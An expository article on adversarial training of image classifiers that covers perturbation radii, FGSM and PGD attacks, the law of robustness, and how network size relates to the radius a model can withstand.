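# Perturbation radius and model size in adversarial training

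## What the radius and the size of a model mean in adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a neural network to inputs that an algorithm has altered to raise the network's error. In image recognition, the algorithm makes small changes to the pixels, and the radius, ε, limits their size. Researchers use the method to make a network resist attackers who tamper with its inputs, or to reduce its mistakes on ordinary, unaltered images. Both uses require choosing ε, and the best choice seems to depend on the size of the network. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* that small classifiers generally did best with weak attacks and large ones with stronger attacks. Studies set radius, strength and size in different ways, so all three need defining before anyone can compare that result with others.

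### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network output that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found such a change for every network and every image they tried. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) cut a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%.

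*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to the sum of many small changes. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the average magnitude of a weight is m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε, and a colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 inputs. Random noise does not have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

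Later work usually fixes the size of the change in advance. The permitted images form a norm ball around the original image x:

$$\{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The max norm, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, measures the largest change to any single value, so each value may move up or down by as much as ε independently of the rest. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 allows a change of four levels. Some papers write this as ε = 4. Papers on MNIST tend to use the scale from 0 to 1, on which the common choice of ε = 0.3 amounts to about 76 levels, far more than is usual for photographs.

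### The min-max objective, FGSM and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the training problem in the form that most later papers adopt:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, y the correct label of image x, δ the change to the image, and L the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation searches the ball for the most harmful change while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. In practice, the training program attacks a batch of images, updates the weights once on the results, and repeats this on the next batch with the new weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this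 update lowers the worst-case loss if the inner search finds a true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss fall steadily.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so an attack is an approximation to it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

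$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The operator Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the ball back to its nearest edge.

At ε = 4/255, a pixel with a value of 120 can end anywhere from 116 to 124. If the gradient at that pixel is positive, however small, FGSM sets the value to 124. Xie and colleagues ran PGD at this radius with a random starting point and five steps of 1/255. If the random start puts the value at 122, three positive gradients in a row would move it to 123, 124 and 125, and the projection would return it to 124. By then the other pixels have moved too, so the gradient at this one may have turned negative, and two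 negative steps would bring the value down to 123 and then 122. PGD can therefore stop inside the ball, while FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge, unless the pixel reaches 0 or 255 first.

### Equal radii, unequal attacks

The radius limits how much an attack may change an input, but the attack's strength also depends on how thoroughly it searches within that limit. Mądry and colleagues took a network they had trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, and attacked it with ε fixed at 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

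The gap can be much wider. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used one-step attacks to train an Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. At ε = 16/255, its accuracy was 73.9% against the one-step attack used in training and, in a closely similar run, only 1.5% against the many-step version of that attack.

An attack's goal matters too. FGSM and PGD as written above are non-targeted: they raise the loss on the correct label and accept any mistake that follows. A targeted attack picks a wrong label and lowers the loss on that label instead, which reverses the sign of the step:

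$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Results differ on whether targeted or non-targeted attacks do more damage. In *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021), an undefended classifier at ε = 8 kept 44.9% accuracy under targeted PGD and 10.9% under non-targeted PGD. Kurakin and colleagues found the opposite with Inception v3 at ε = 16/255. Accuracy fell to 1.5% under a many-step attack towards the network's least likely label, but only to 23.2% under a non-targeted attack with the same radius, step size and number of steps. The choice of target evidently matters a good deal, and there seems to be no fixed conversion between the two kinds of attack.

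ImageNet studies often use targeted attacks in both training and testing. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) follows this convention and draws the target label at random. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, reports all its ImageNet accuracies for targeted attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, objected that robustness to targeted attacks alone is a weaker property than robustness to non-targeted ones. It also argued that training on targeted attacks no longer solves the min-max problem, because the inner search no longer maximises the loss on the correct label. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 sharply reduced the defence's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps at ε = 16/255, they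 measured an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with the claimed 27.9%. The defence's developers replied that the higher figure came from models they had not released, so the extra steps may not account for the whole difference.

Some experiments that vary the radius also vary the number of steps. Xie and colleagues used ε + 1 steps of one level each for radii of 2, 3 and 4, and a single step for a radius of 1. Their comparison of "attack strengths" therefore cannot separate the effect of the radius from that of the step count.

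### Training radius and test radius

A robustness study uses the radius ε twice, once to generate adversarial examples for training and once to test the trained network. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images, which correspond to a test radius of zero.

Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD at one radius and tested at many. Accuracy was equal or better at test radii below the training radius, but on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after the test radius passed the training value of 0.3. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at a constant radius became robust only to that radius. They recommended drawing ε at random for each training image, from a distribution between 0 and 16 levels. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples, which lie at the edge of the ball, whereas PGD also produces examples from its interior.

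### What each aim requires of the radius

In a defence, the radius ε describes the attacks that the model should withstand. Mądry and colleagues chose the set of permitted changes to capture images that look alike to a person, which puts an upper limit on ε. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier could then succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a lower limit on the grounds that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of the stored image, roughly 1/255. Between these limits, the designer has to decide which attacks matter. A small network that trains badly at 8/255 may train well at 4/255, but the designer still has to test it at the radius chosen for the threat, because an attacker can make the same changes to an image whatever the size of the network.

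When the aim is clean accuracy, adversarial images are a form of data augmentation, which means adding training images made by modifying existing ones. Since there is no attacker to defend against, the radius is a free setting, like the learning rate, and should be chosen to give the highest accuracy on unaltered images held back from training. The ball itself is also optional. When Xie and colleagues removed the projection from PGD and let pixels move as far as five steps would take them, the largest network in that test scored 85.3% on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% with the projection.

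Adversarial training has sometimes improved both robustness and accuracy on clean examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST with half the weight of the loss on FGSM examples, and the test error of one network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its test error averaged 0.782%, and its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues gained robustness to one-step attacks, but clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They tentatively suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. This helps when data are scarce and the network overfits. On ImageNet, good networks of the time still made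 many errors on the training set itself, so the constraint could hurt accuracy more than it helped.

### Three ways of mixing clean and adversarial images

The min-max objective as Mądry and colleagues wrote it uses adversarial images only. A common alternative adds the loss on the clean image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

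The proportions of clean and adversarial images vary. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and gave each of these a weight of 0.3 relative to a clean image.

Xie and colleagues kept the combined loss but changed the network's normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network by the mean and variance of the current batch of images. If clean and adversarial images produce different statistics, a single estimate for both will fit neither well. They suspected that this mismatch was a key cause of the lost clean accuracy. Their method, AdvProp, adds an auxiliary set of normalisation layers for adversarial images and shares all other weights between the two kinds of image. AdvProp uses the auxiliary layers both to generate adversarial images and to process them, then drops these layers after training, so the finished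 network is no larger than before.

The mixture of clean and adversarial images in training has a large effect on clean accuracy even when the attack stays the same. With five-step PGD at ε = 4/255, the mid-sized EfficientNet-B3 reached 78.2% on ImageNet when trained on adversarial images alone and 81.8% with AdvProp. The combined loss with shared normalisation scored about half a point below AdvProp, and training on clean images alone gave 81.7%. A radius that lowers clean accuracy under one mixture may therefore not lower it under another.

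### Measures of capacity

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Experimenters cannot measure capacity directly in networks of practical size, so they enlarge a network in a specific way and treat the larger network as having more capacity.

The easiest way to change a model's size is to change its width. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubled its width. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were up to ten times wider. Kurakin and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3 by factors from 0.5 to 2. Doubling the filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so a modest range of widths covers a large range of parameter counts. Depth is the other usual choice. Kurakin and colleagues also added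 two blocks of layers to Inception v3, but they considered the width experiments better controlled because adding depth changed many aspects of the design at once.

EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers from Google with sizes from B0 to B7, increases width, depth and input resolution together. This makes the networks efficient, but it also makes the effect of size harder to separate from that of resolution. Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation implies that the same ε spread over more pixels can shift a network's output further, unless the weights shrink to compensate, so 4/255 may not be quite the same attack on B7 as on B0. Design also matters, apart from size. Xie and colleagues found that, compared with vanilla training, the combined loss with shared normalisation raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 but lowered that of ResNet-200, a very deep network of an older design. Comparisons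 within one family are therefore a safer guide to the effect of size.

EfficientDet is a corresponding family of object detectors, which find and label every object in an image instead of giving the whole image one label. Detectors are usually tested on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object categories. The score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and is averaged over the categories. It is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, with fewer false alarms and better-placed boxes. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained sizes D0 to D5. D0 has fewer than 4 million parameters, and D5 scores above 50 mAP. Some sizes did better with targeted attacks and others with non-targeted ones. The main results give the best score for each size, so the kind of attack varies along with the size of the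 detector.

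## Theory: why a larger radius can require a larger network

A robust classifier has to separate the norm balls around the data points, not just the points themselves. Mądry and colleagues argued that a boundary between balls can be much more complicated than one between points, so a network may need more capacity to represent it. Three points in a plane are enough to show the effect.

### A three-point example

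Suppose there are positive examples at (0, 1) and (4, 1) and a negative example at (2, 0). Under the max norm, the ball around each point is a square of half-width ε. A straight line can separate the positive squares from the negative one only if ε is below 0.5.

The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the positive squares from the negative square whenever ε < 0.5, because the positive squares reach down to a height of 1 − ε and the negative square reaches up to ε. If ε is 0.5 or more, the points (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) lie in the positive squares, and their midpoint, (2, 0.5), lies in the negative square. Any line that has two points on one side also has their midpoint on that side, so no line can classify all three correctly.

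The squares themselves do not touch until ε = 1, because the centre of each positive square is 2 units to the left or right of the negative centre. Below that radius, the rule "positive if |x − 2| > 1", where x is the horizontal coordinate, classifies every point in the three squares correctly. In the positive squares, x lies within ε of 0 or 4, so |x − 2| is at least 2 − ε, which exceeds 1. In the negative square, |x − 2| is at most ε, which is less than 1.

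A network can compute this rule with two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$|x-2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$$

One such unit is not enough because its output varies monotonically along a single direction, so its decision boundary is again a straight line. No straight line works for radii between 0.5 and 1, but the larger network does.

The same example shows how a radius can cost a small model accuracy on unaltered points. Train a linear classifier on the min-max objective with the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes. The points are symmetric about x = 2, so the best linear score depends only on height and has the form vh + b, where h is the height. An attacker can lower the score of a positive point, or raise that of the negative point, by ε|v|. At v = 0 the classifier ignores its input, and the best it can do is to give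 every point a probability of 2/3 of being positive. Increasing v slightly from there changes the total loss at a rate of

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\varepsilon) + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon = \tfrac{2}{3}(2\varepsilon - 1)$$

If ε is below 0.5, the rate is negative and training moves towards a useful line. If ε is above 0.5, the rate is positive, and negative values of v are worse still. Because the objective is convex, the best linear classifier is then one that ignores its input. It labels all three points positive and gets one unaltered point wrong, although ordinary training would find a line that gets all three right. Small image classifiers trained on strong attacks can similarly end up giving the same answer for every image.

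### The law of robustness

Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a smooth fit to n noisy labels takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions. A fit f is smooth in this sense if its Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), stays bounded. Lip(f) is the largest ratio between a change in the function's output and the change in input that causes it.

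Their theorem covers a class of functions with p parameters and holds, with high probability, for every function in the class at once:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\gamma \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The noise level σ² is the average variance left in the label once the input is known, and the theorem requires it to be above zero. The margin γ is how far the training error falls below σ². The parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes in them must have a limited effect on the output. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within roughly L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions have this property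 when their samples typically have length about 1, and so do uniform distributions on spheres. The theorem also allows mixtures of these distributions.

A simplified version of the proof, which assumes random labels of +1 and −1 and a perfect fit, shows where the product nd comes from. The values of a single function with Lipschitz constant L cluster around their average by isoperimetry, so the function cannot often be near +1 and also often near −1. For at least one of these labels, the probability of being near it is at most about exp(−d/L²). Since both labels occur many times, the chance that this function fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

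The bound is nearly the best possible. A function can store all n training points and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump at each point with its height set by the label. If the points are far apart, as random points in high dimensions are, the function is smooth and fits the data exactly.

Bubeck and Sellke also found that a small network cannot avoid the bound by learning to imitate a large robust one (distillation) unless the large network is exponentially large. This is because the large network's size loosens the small network's bound only by a logarithmic factor.

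They compared the law with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion that they call highly speculative. In those networks, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters, while counting one parameter per label gives tens of thousands. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. That estimate assumes 14 million images, but ImageNet classifiers usually train on a subset of about 1.3 million. Using the subset's size would reduce the estimate about tenfold.

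### A rule of thumb for the radius

The law does not mention a radius, but a short argument brings one in. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 on positive images and −1 on negative ones, and decides by the sign of its output. If its Lipschitz constant is below 1/ε, a change of length ε moves the output by less than 1, which cannot take it across zero. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, gave a function that is this smooth for any two classes A and B that lie at least 2ε apart:

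$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}$$

It equals +1 on A and −1 on B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε. A network that aims for the same smoothness must have enough parameters for the lower bound in the law to fall below 1/ε:

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} \lesssim \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \gtrsim nd\,\varepsilon^2$$

Doubling the radius would then require four times as many parameters. If the largest model in a family has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest, it could tolerate four times the radius.

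At best, the rule predicts ratios of this kind. For 1.3 million ImageNet images with 150,000 inputs each, and ε = 4/255 as a fraction of the pixel range, ndε² is nearly 50 million parameters, which is a plausible size for an image classifier. If the effective dimension is a hundred times smaller than the number of inputs, the estimate drops to under half a million. The constants that the law leaves out could also change the estimate by a large factor.

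The rule is also not a theorem about trained classifiers, even as a statement about ratios. The law bounds the global Lipschitz constant, which depends on the steepest part of the function. A classifier can be robust even if this constant is large. For example, if its output jumps from −1 to +1 halfway between two well-separated classes, the constant is very large, but no image lies near the jump. A network with fewer than ndε² parameters therefore lacks one guarantee of robustness but may still be robust. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) makes a related criticism, that global Lipschitz bounds are often too pessimistic. The ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and a sigmoid multiplied by four all have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but they respond differently to large changes in input.

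The law also measures changes by their Euclidean length, whereas most attacks on images use the max norm. A change of ε to each of d pixels has a Euclidean length of ε√d, so converting between the norms depends on the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke expect a version of the law to hold for the max norm. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives bounds for a range of norms, including Euclidean length, without assuming that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Without that assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a robust fit. The factor d in the rule of thumb thus depends on isoperimetry, which nobody has verified for photographs.

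The proof requires noisy labels. If the images fully determined the labels, the class of functions might contain a smooth one that was always right, and no lower bound on size would follow. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the noise as the share of images that a good ordinary model gets wrong, a couple of per cent on MNIST. The bound applies only to a network whose training error is below the noise level. They note that stopping training early could avoid the bound.

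Researchers have since removed some of the other restrictions. The original theorem concerns squared error, which suits regression better than classification. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended results of this type to a family of losses that includes the common ones for classification. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) has versions for functions with several outputs, for samples that depend on one another, and for inputs with weaker concentration than isoperimetry requires. However, the law connects the fit to the training data with the Lipschitz constant, and neither determines robust accuracy on new images, which is what experimenters measure.

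### When accurate classifiers are simple and robust ones are not

The law gives a minimum size for smooth fits but does not show that robust classification is harder than ordinary classification. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, compared the two directly by building artificial tasks in which a simple classifier can be accurate, but every simple classifier is vulnerable to attack and a more complex one is robust.

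In one task, each of n inputs is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. A linear classifier that adds up the inputs is almost always right when n is large, because the sum is usually close to 0.02n on the correct side of zero. An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 0.5n and reverse the answer, although uniform random noise of the same size does little harm. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier fails on at least a constant fraction of attacked examples, however large n becomes. A classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 removes the attack completely and is almost always right.

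As in the three-point example, the radius determines whether the simple model is good enough. For large n, the plain sum works for any radius below 0.02, because the attacker can then shift it by less than 0.02n. The rounding classifier works for any radius below 1.

Rounding is only a small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran built a task with a much larger gap in complexity between ordinary and robust classifiers. The input is a string z of n binary digits plus one extra number, which is ε if the label is 1 and 0 if it is 0. The label is g(z), where g is a function that takes exponentially long to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra number and is never wrong. An attacker with radius ε can erase that number, and the classifier must then compute g to find the label. A robust classifier exists, but any classifier that runs in less than exponential time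 does hardly better than guessing under this attack.

Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function g is unlikely to appear in nature. He suggests a milder version in which g is too hard only for networks of the size being considered. If images contain many clues of different strengths, a larger radius would remove more of them and force the network to use clues that take more computation, so the required size would grow gradually with the radius. This reading of the construction is plausible, but the proof concerns artificial tasks and does not show that photographs have this structure.

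Linear classifiers in the 51% task face a conflict between robust and clean accuracy, because those that use more inputs are more accurate on clean data but easier to attack. The conflict disappears once the class of models includes the rounding classifier. It therefore comes from the limits of the model in this task, whereas other researchers had argued that some tasks make the conflict unavoidable.

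### Lower bounds on network size

Li and colleagues distinguished fitting the training images robustly from being robust on new ones. For n training images in two classes that lie 2ε apart, they proved that a ReLU network with about nd weights can classify every image correctly under any attack with a radius below ε/2. Classifying them this robustly requires at least on the order of √(nd) weights. The upper bound of about nd matches the law of robustness, but their proof assumes neither label noise nor isoperimetry, and it covers the max norm as well as Euclidean distance.

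Li and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, robustness on new images requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d. This holds even when a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters could label every unaltered image correctly. The proof uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. It applies to any class of models, including ReLU networks, whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

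If the images lie on a surface with only k dimensions inside the space of all pixel values, the required network size is exponential in k instead. Li and colleagues conjecture that the bound explains why robust accuracy drops so much between training and test images. However, the bound describes the hardest distributions that satisfy the assumptions, and real photographs may be considerably easier.

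These bounds support a link between size and robustness, but they reveal less about the radius. The exponential lower bound holds at arbitrarily small radii, so it gives no reason why 8/255 should need a larger network than 4/255. The radius does affect the size that Li and colleagues show to be sufficient. For attacks with radius cε, where c is between 0 and 1, a network with about

$$\big((1-c)\,\varepsilon\big)^{-d}$$

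parameters can classify without error. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplies this number by 2 to the power d. The figure is an upper limit on what a network needs, so it only suggests that the cost rises steeply as the balls of the two classes come close to touching.

### A safe radius that grows with capacity

A recent result on language models has the same square-root form as the rule of thumb. In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, analysed a simplified model with one layer of linear attention, which predicts numbers from N examples of a linear relationship. The adversary shifts the distribution from which the tasks come. The radius ρ limits the shift in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution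 into another. They bound the worst-case error by

$$\text{error without a shift} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where m is the width of an attention head and serves as the measure of capacity. If m quadruples, ρ can double without increasing the term that contains m. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest safe radius grows in proportion to √m, or equivalently that the required capacity grows with the square of the radius.

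Experiments on synthetic tasks tested whether the safe radius grows in proportion to √m, with m set to 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 and eight random seeds. To make the test harder, the researchers gave the inputs unequal variances, drew the noise from a distribution with frequent extreme values, and allowed only 10 or 20 examples. The correlation between the safe radius and √m was 0.991. On logarithmic axes, the slope was 0.453, compared with the predicted 0.5, so quadrupling m multiplied the safe radius by about 1.87 instead of 2.

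The match with ndε² is weaker support than it looks. The radius ρ measures a shift in the population of tasks and has no fixed relation to a change in pixels. The analysis also relies on a formula for the trained model's predictions that does not contain m. The factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how attention heads scale, so the dependence on capacity is partly assumed. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained language models by reversing some of the labels in the prompt, and size did not reliably predict how many reversed labels a model tolerated. In the Qwen2.5 family, with four examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more reversed labels than the 7-billion-parameter model (60% compared with 57%).

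### Linear models in which size hurts

Extra parameters can also make a model easier to attack. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, studied linear regression with more input features than training examples. The effect of an attack on a linear model has an exact formula. If the prediction is βᵀx and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the worst squared error is

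$$\big(|y-\beta^{\top}x| + \varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_1\big)^2$$

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For attacks limited in Euclidean length, the Euclidean norm ‖β‖₂ takes its place. Robustness therefore depends on how these norms change as the number of features, m, increases.

One of their examples has many weak features. The target y has a variance of 1, and each of the m features is the target plus equally strong noise, all divided by √m. The best predictor gives every feature a weight of 1/√m, and its expected squared error on clean data is 1/m. But the weights add up to √m, so the error under attack is at least 1/m + ε²m. With a radius of ε = 0.1 and 100 features, the clean error is 0.01 and the error under attack is at least 1.01, which is worse than always predicting zero. With 10,000 features, the larger model's clean error falls to 0.0001, but its error under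 attack exceeds 100.

Whether the error under a max-norm attack grows with the number of features, m, depends on how the inputs are scaled. When many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, a standard choice is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Ribeiro and Schön showed that, for features of fixed variance, this norm shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Their experiments indicate that ‖β‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, stays about constant. Dividing all the inputs by √m keeps the typical length of an input vector constant as m grows, but the weights must then be √m times larger to compensate, and the attacked error increases without limit. If the inputs are instead divided by √(log m), which keeps the typical size of the largest feature constant, the attacked error hardly grows.

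Images resemble the second case more closely, since a pixel's range of values doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Each new parameter in linear regression also comes with a new input that the attacker can change, whereas a wider neural network has more parameters but receives the same pixels. The comparison fits a family such as EfficientNet better, because its larger members also take larger images.

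When Ribeiro and Schön trained the linear model on max-norm attacks, its error under attack no longer rose indefinitely with the number of features, even with the inputs divided by √m. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared Euclidean norm of the weights, did not prevent the rise. When they trained on Euclidean attacks with a sufficiently large radius, all the weights became zero at every number of features. The same collapse occurs in the three-point example, but here adding parameters did not prevent it.

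Increasing a network's size may harm generalisation in adversarial training less than earlier bounds suggested. Those bounds became worse as networks grew wider and deeper. Chu derived a bound that does not depend on width or depth for the gap between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. In experiments with real data, the gap also did not grow with width or depth.

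### When the classes overlap

No network, however large, can be perfectly robust if the balls around images of different classes overlap. Suppose a cat image and a dog image differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. The image halfway between them lies within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either one into it. A classifier has to give that image a single label, which is wrong for one of the two originals. Li and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Their function f also shows the converse, that if every pair of images from different classes lies at least 2ε apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists, though it may be very large.

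In the three-point example, the limit is ε = 1. At that radius, the square around the negative point touches the squares around both positive points, so every classifier must fail on either the negative point or both positive points. The best worst-case accuracy is therefore two out of three, which a classifier can achieve by labeling everything positive. For ε between 0.5 and 1, adding a second ReLU unit solves the problem, but from ε = 1 onwards no network of any size can do better than this constant classifier.

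The radii in common use seem to be well within this limit for real images. Li and colleagues cite 2020 measurements by Yang and colleagues showing that images of different classes usually lie much further apart than these radii. If a network fails at such a radius, the cause is probably something else, such as too little capacity, too few training images or a training method that does not find the robust solution.

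## Experiments on classifiers trained to resist attacks

The first sign that robust training might need large networks came in 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues tried to train Inception v3 on many-step attacks. The network did not become robust, and its clean accuracy fell significantly. They suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might take a much larger model. Most later experiments have varied the network and kept the radius fixed. They provide good evidence that size helps at a given radius, but much less evidence about which radius suits a given size.

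### Inception v3 at several widths and depths

For the rest of their work, Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks. At each width, from half to twice the usual, they trained one network on clean images only and another on their mixture of clean images and adversarial images with random perturbation radii. Clean accuracy kept rising with width, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Because wider networks had more accuracy to lose, the researchers measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a ratio of 1 means the attack did not reduce accuracy.

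Under one-step attacks, the ratio for adversarially trained networks rose consistently with width and approached 1 at twice the usual width. Under many-step attacks, the ratio still mostly rose with width, but no network came near 1. The many-step results are weak evidence about size because one-step training gave hardly any protection against those attacks. At 16/255, the network of usual width scored 1.5% with adversarial training and 0.7% without it.

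The ratio can also be misleading. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM at 16/255, accuracy was 87.0% on attacked images and 76.6% on clean ones. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the altered pixels contain information about that label, which a network can learn to use. The researchers called this effect label leaking and avoided it in the size experiments by aiming the attack at the label to which the network gave the lowest probability.

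They also compared the standard network with a deeper one that had two extra blocks of layers. After adversarial training, the two networks had the following accuracies under one-step attacks:

| Test radius | Standard depth | Two extra blocks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 77.6% | 78.1% | 0.5 |
| 2/255 | 73.5% | 75.4% | 1.9 |
| 4/255 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 1.7 |
| 8/255 | 74.5% | 75.6% | 1.1 |
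| 16/255 | 73.9% | 74.4% | 0.5 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points in the deeper network and 0.8 points in the standard one. The gain from depth was largest at the smallest test radius, although the theory would suggest the opposite. However, this comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the training distribution favoured small radii, so the deeper network was trained more at 2/255 than at 16/255.

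### Small networks that give one answer

Mądry and colleagues succeeded with many-step training on smaller images. They trained networks of each size separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. The radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The smallest MNIST network had layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and the numbers of filters and units doubled with each increase in size.

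When Mądry and colleagues trained the smallest networks with PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image. The same networks became accurate when trained on clean images. MNIST contains ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so a constant answer is right about 10% of the time, with or without an attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that a small network must give up accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness. The linear classifier in the three-point example also gives the same answer for every input once the radius exceeds 0.5.

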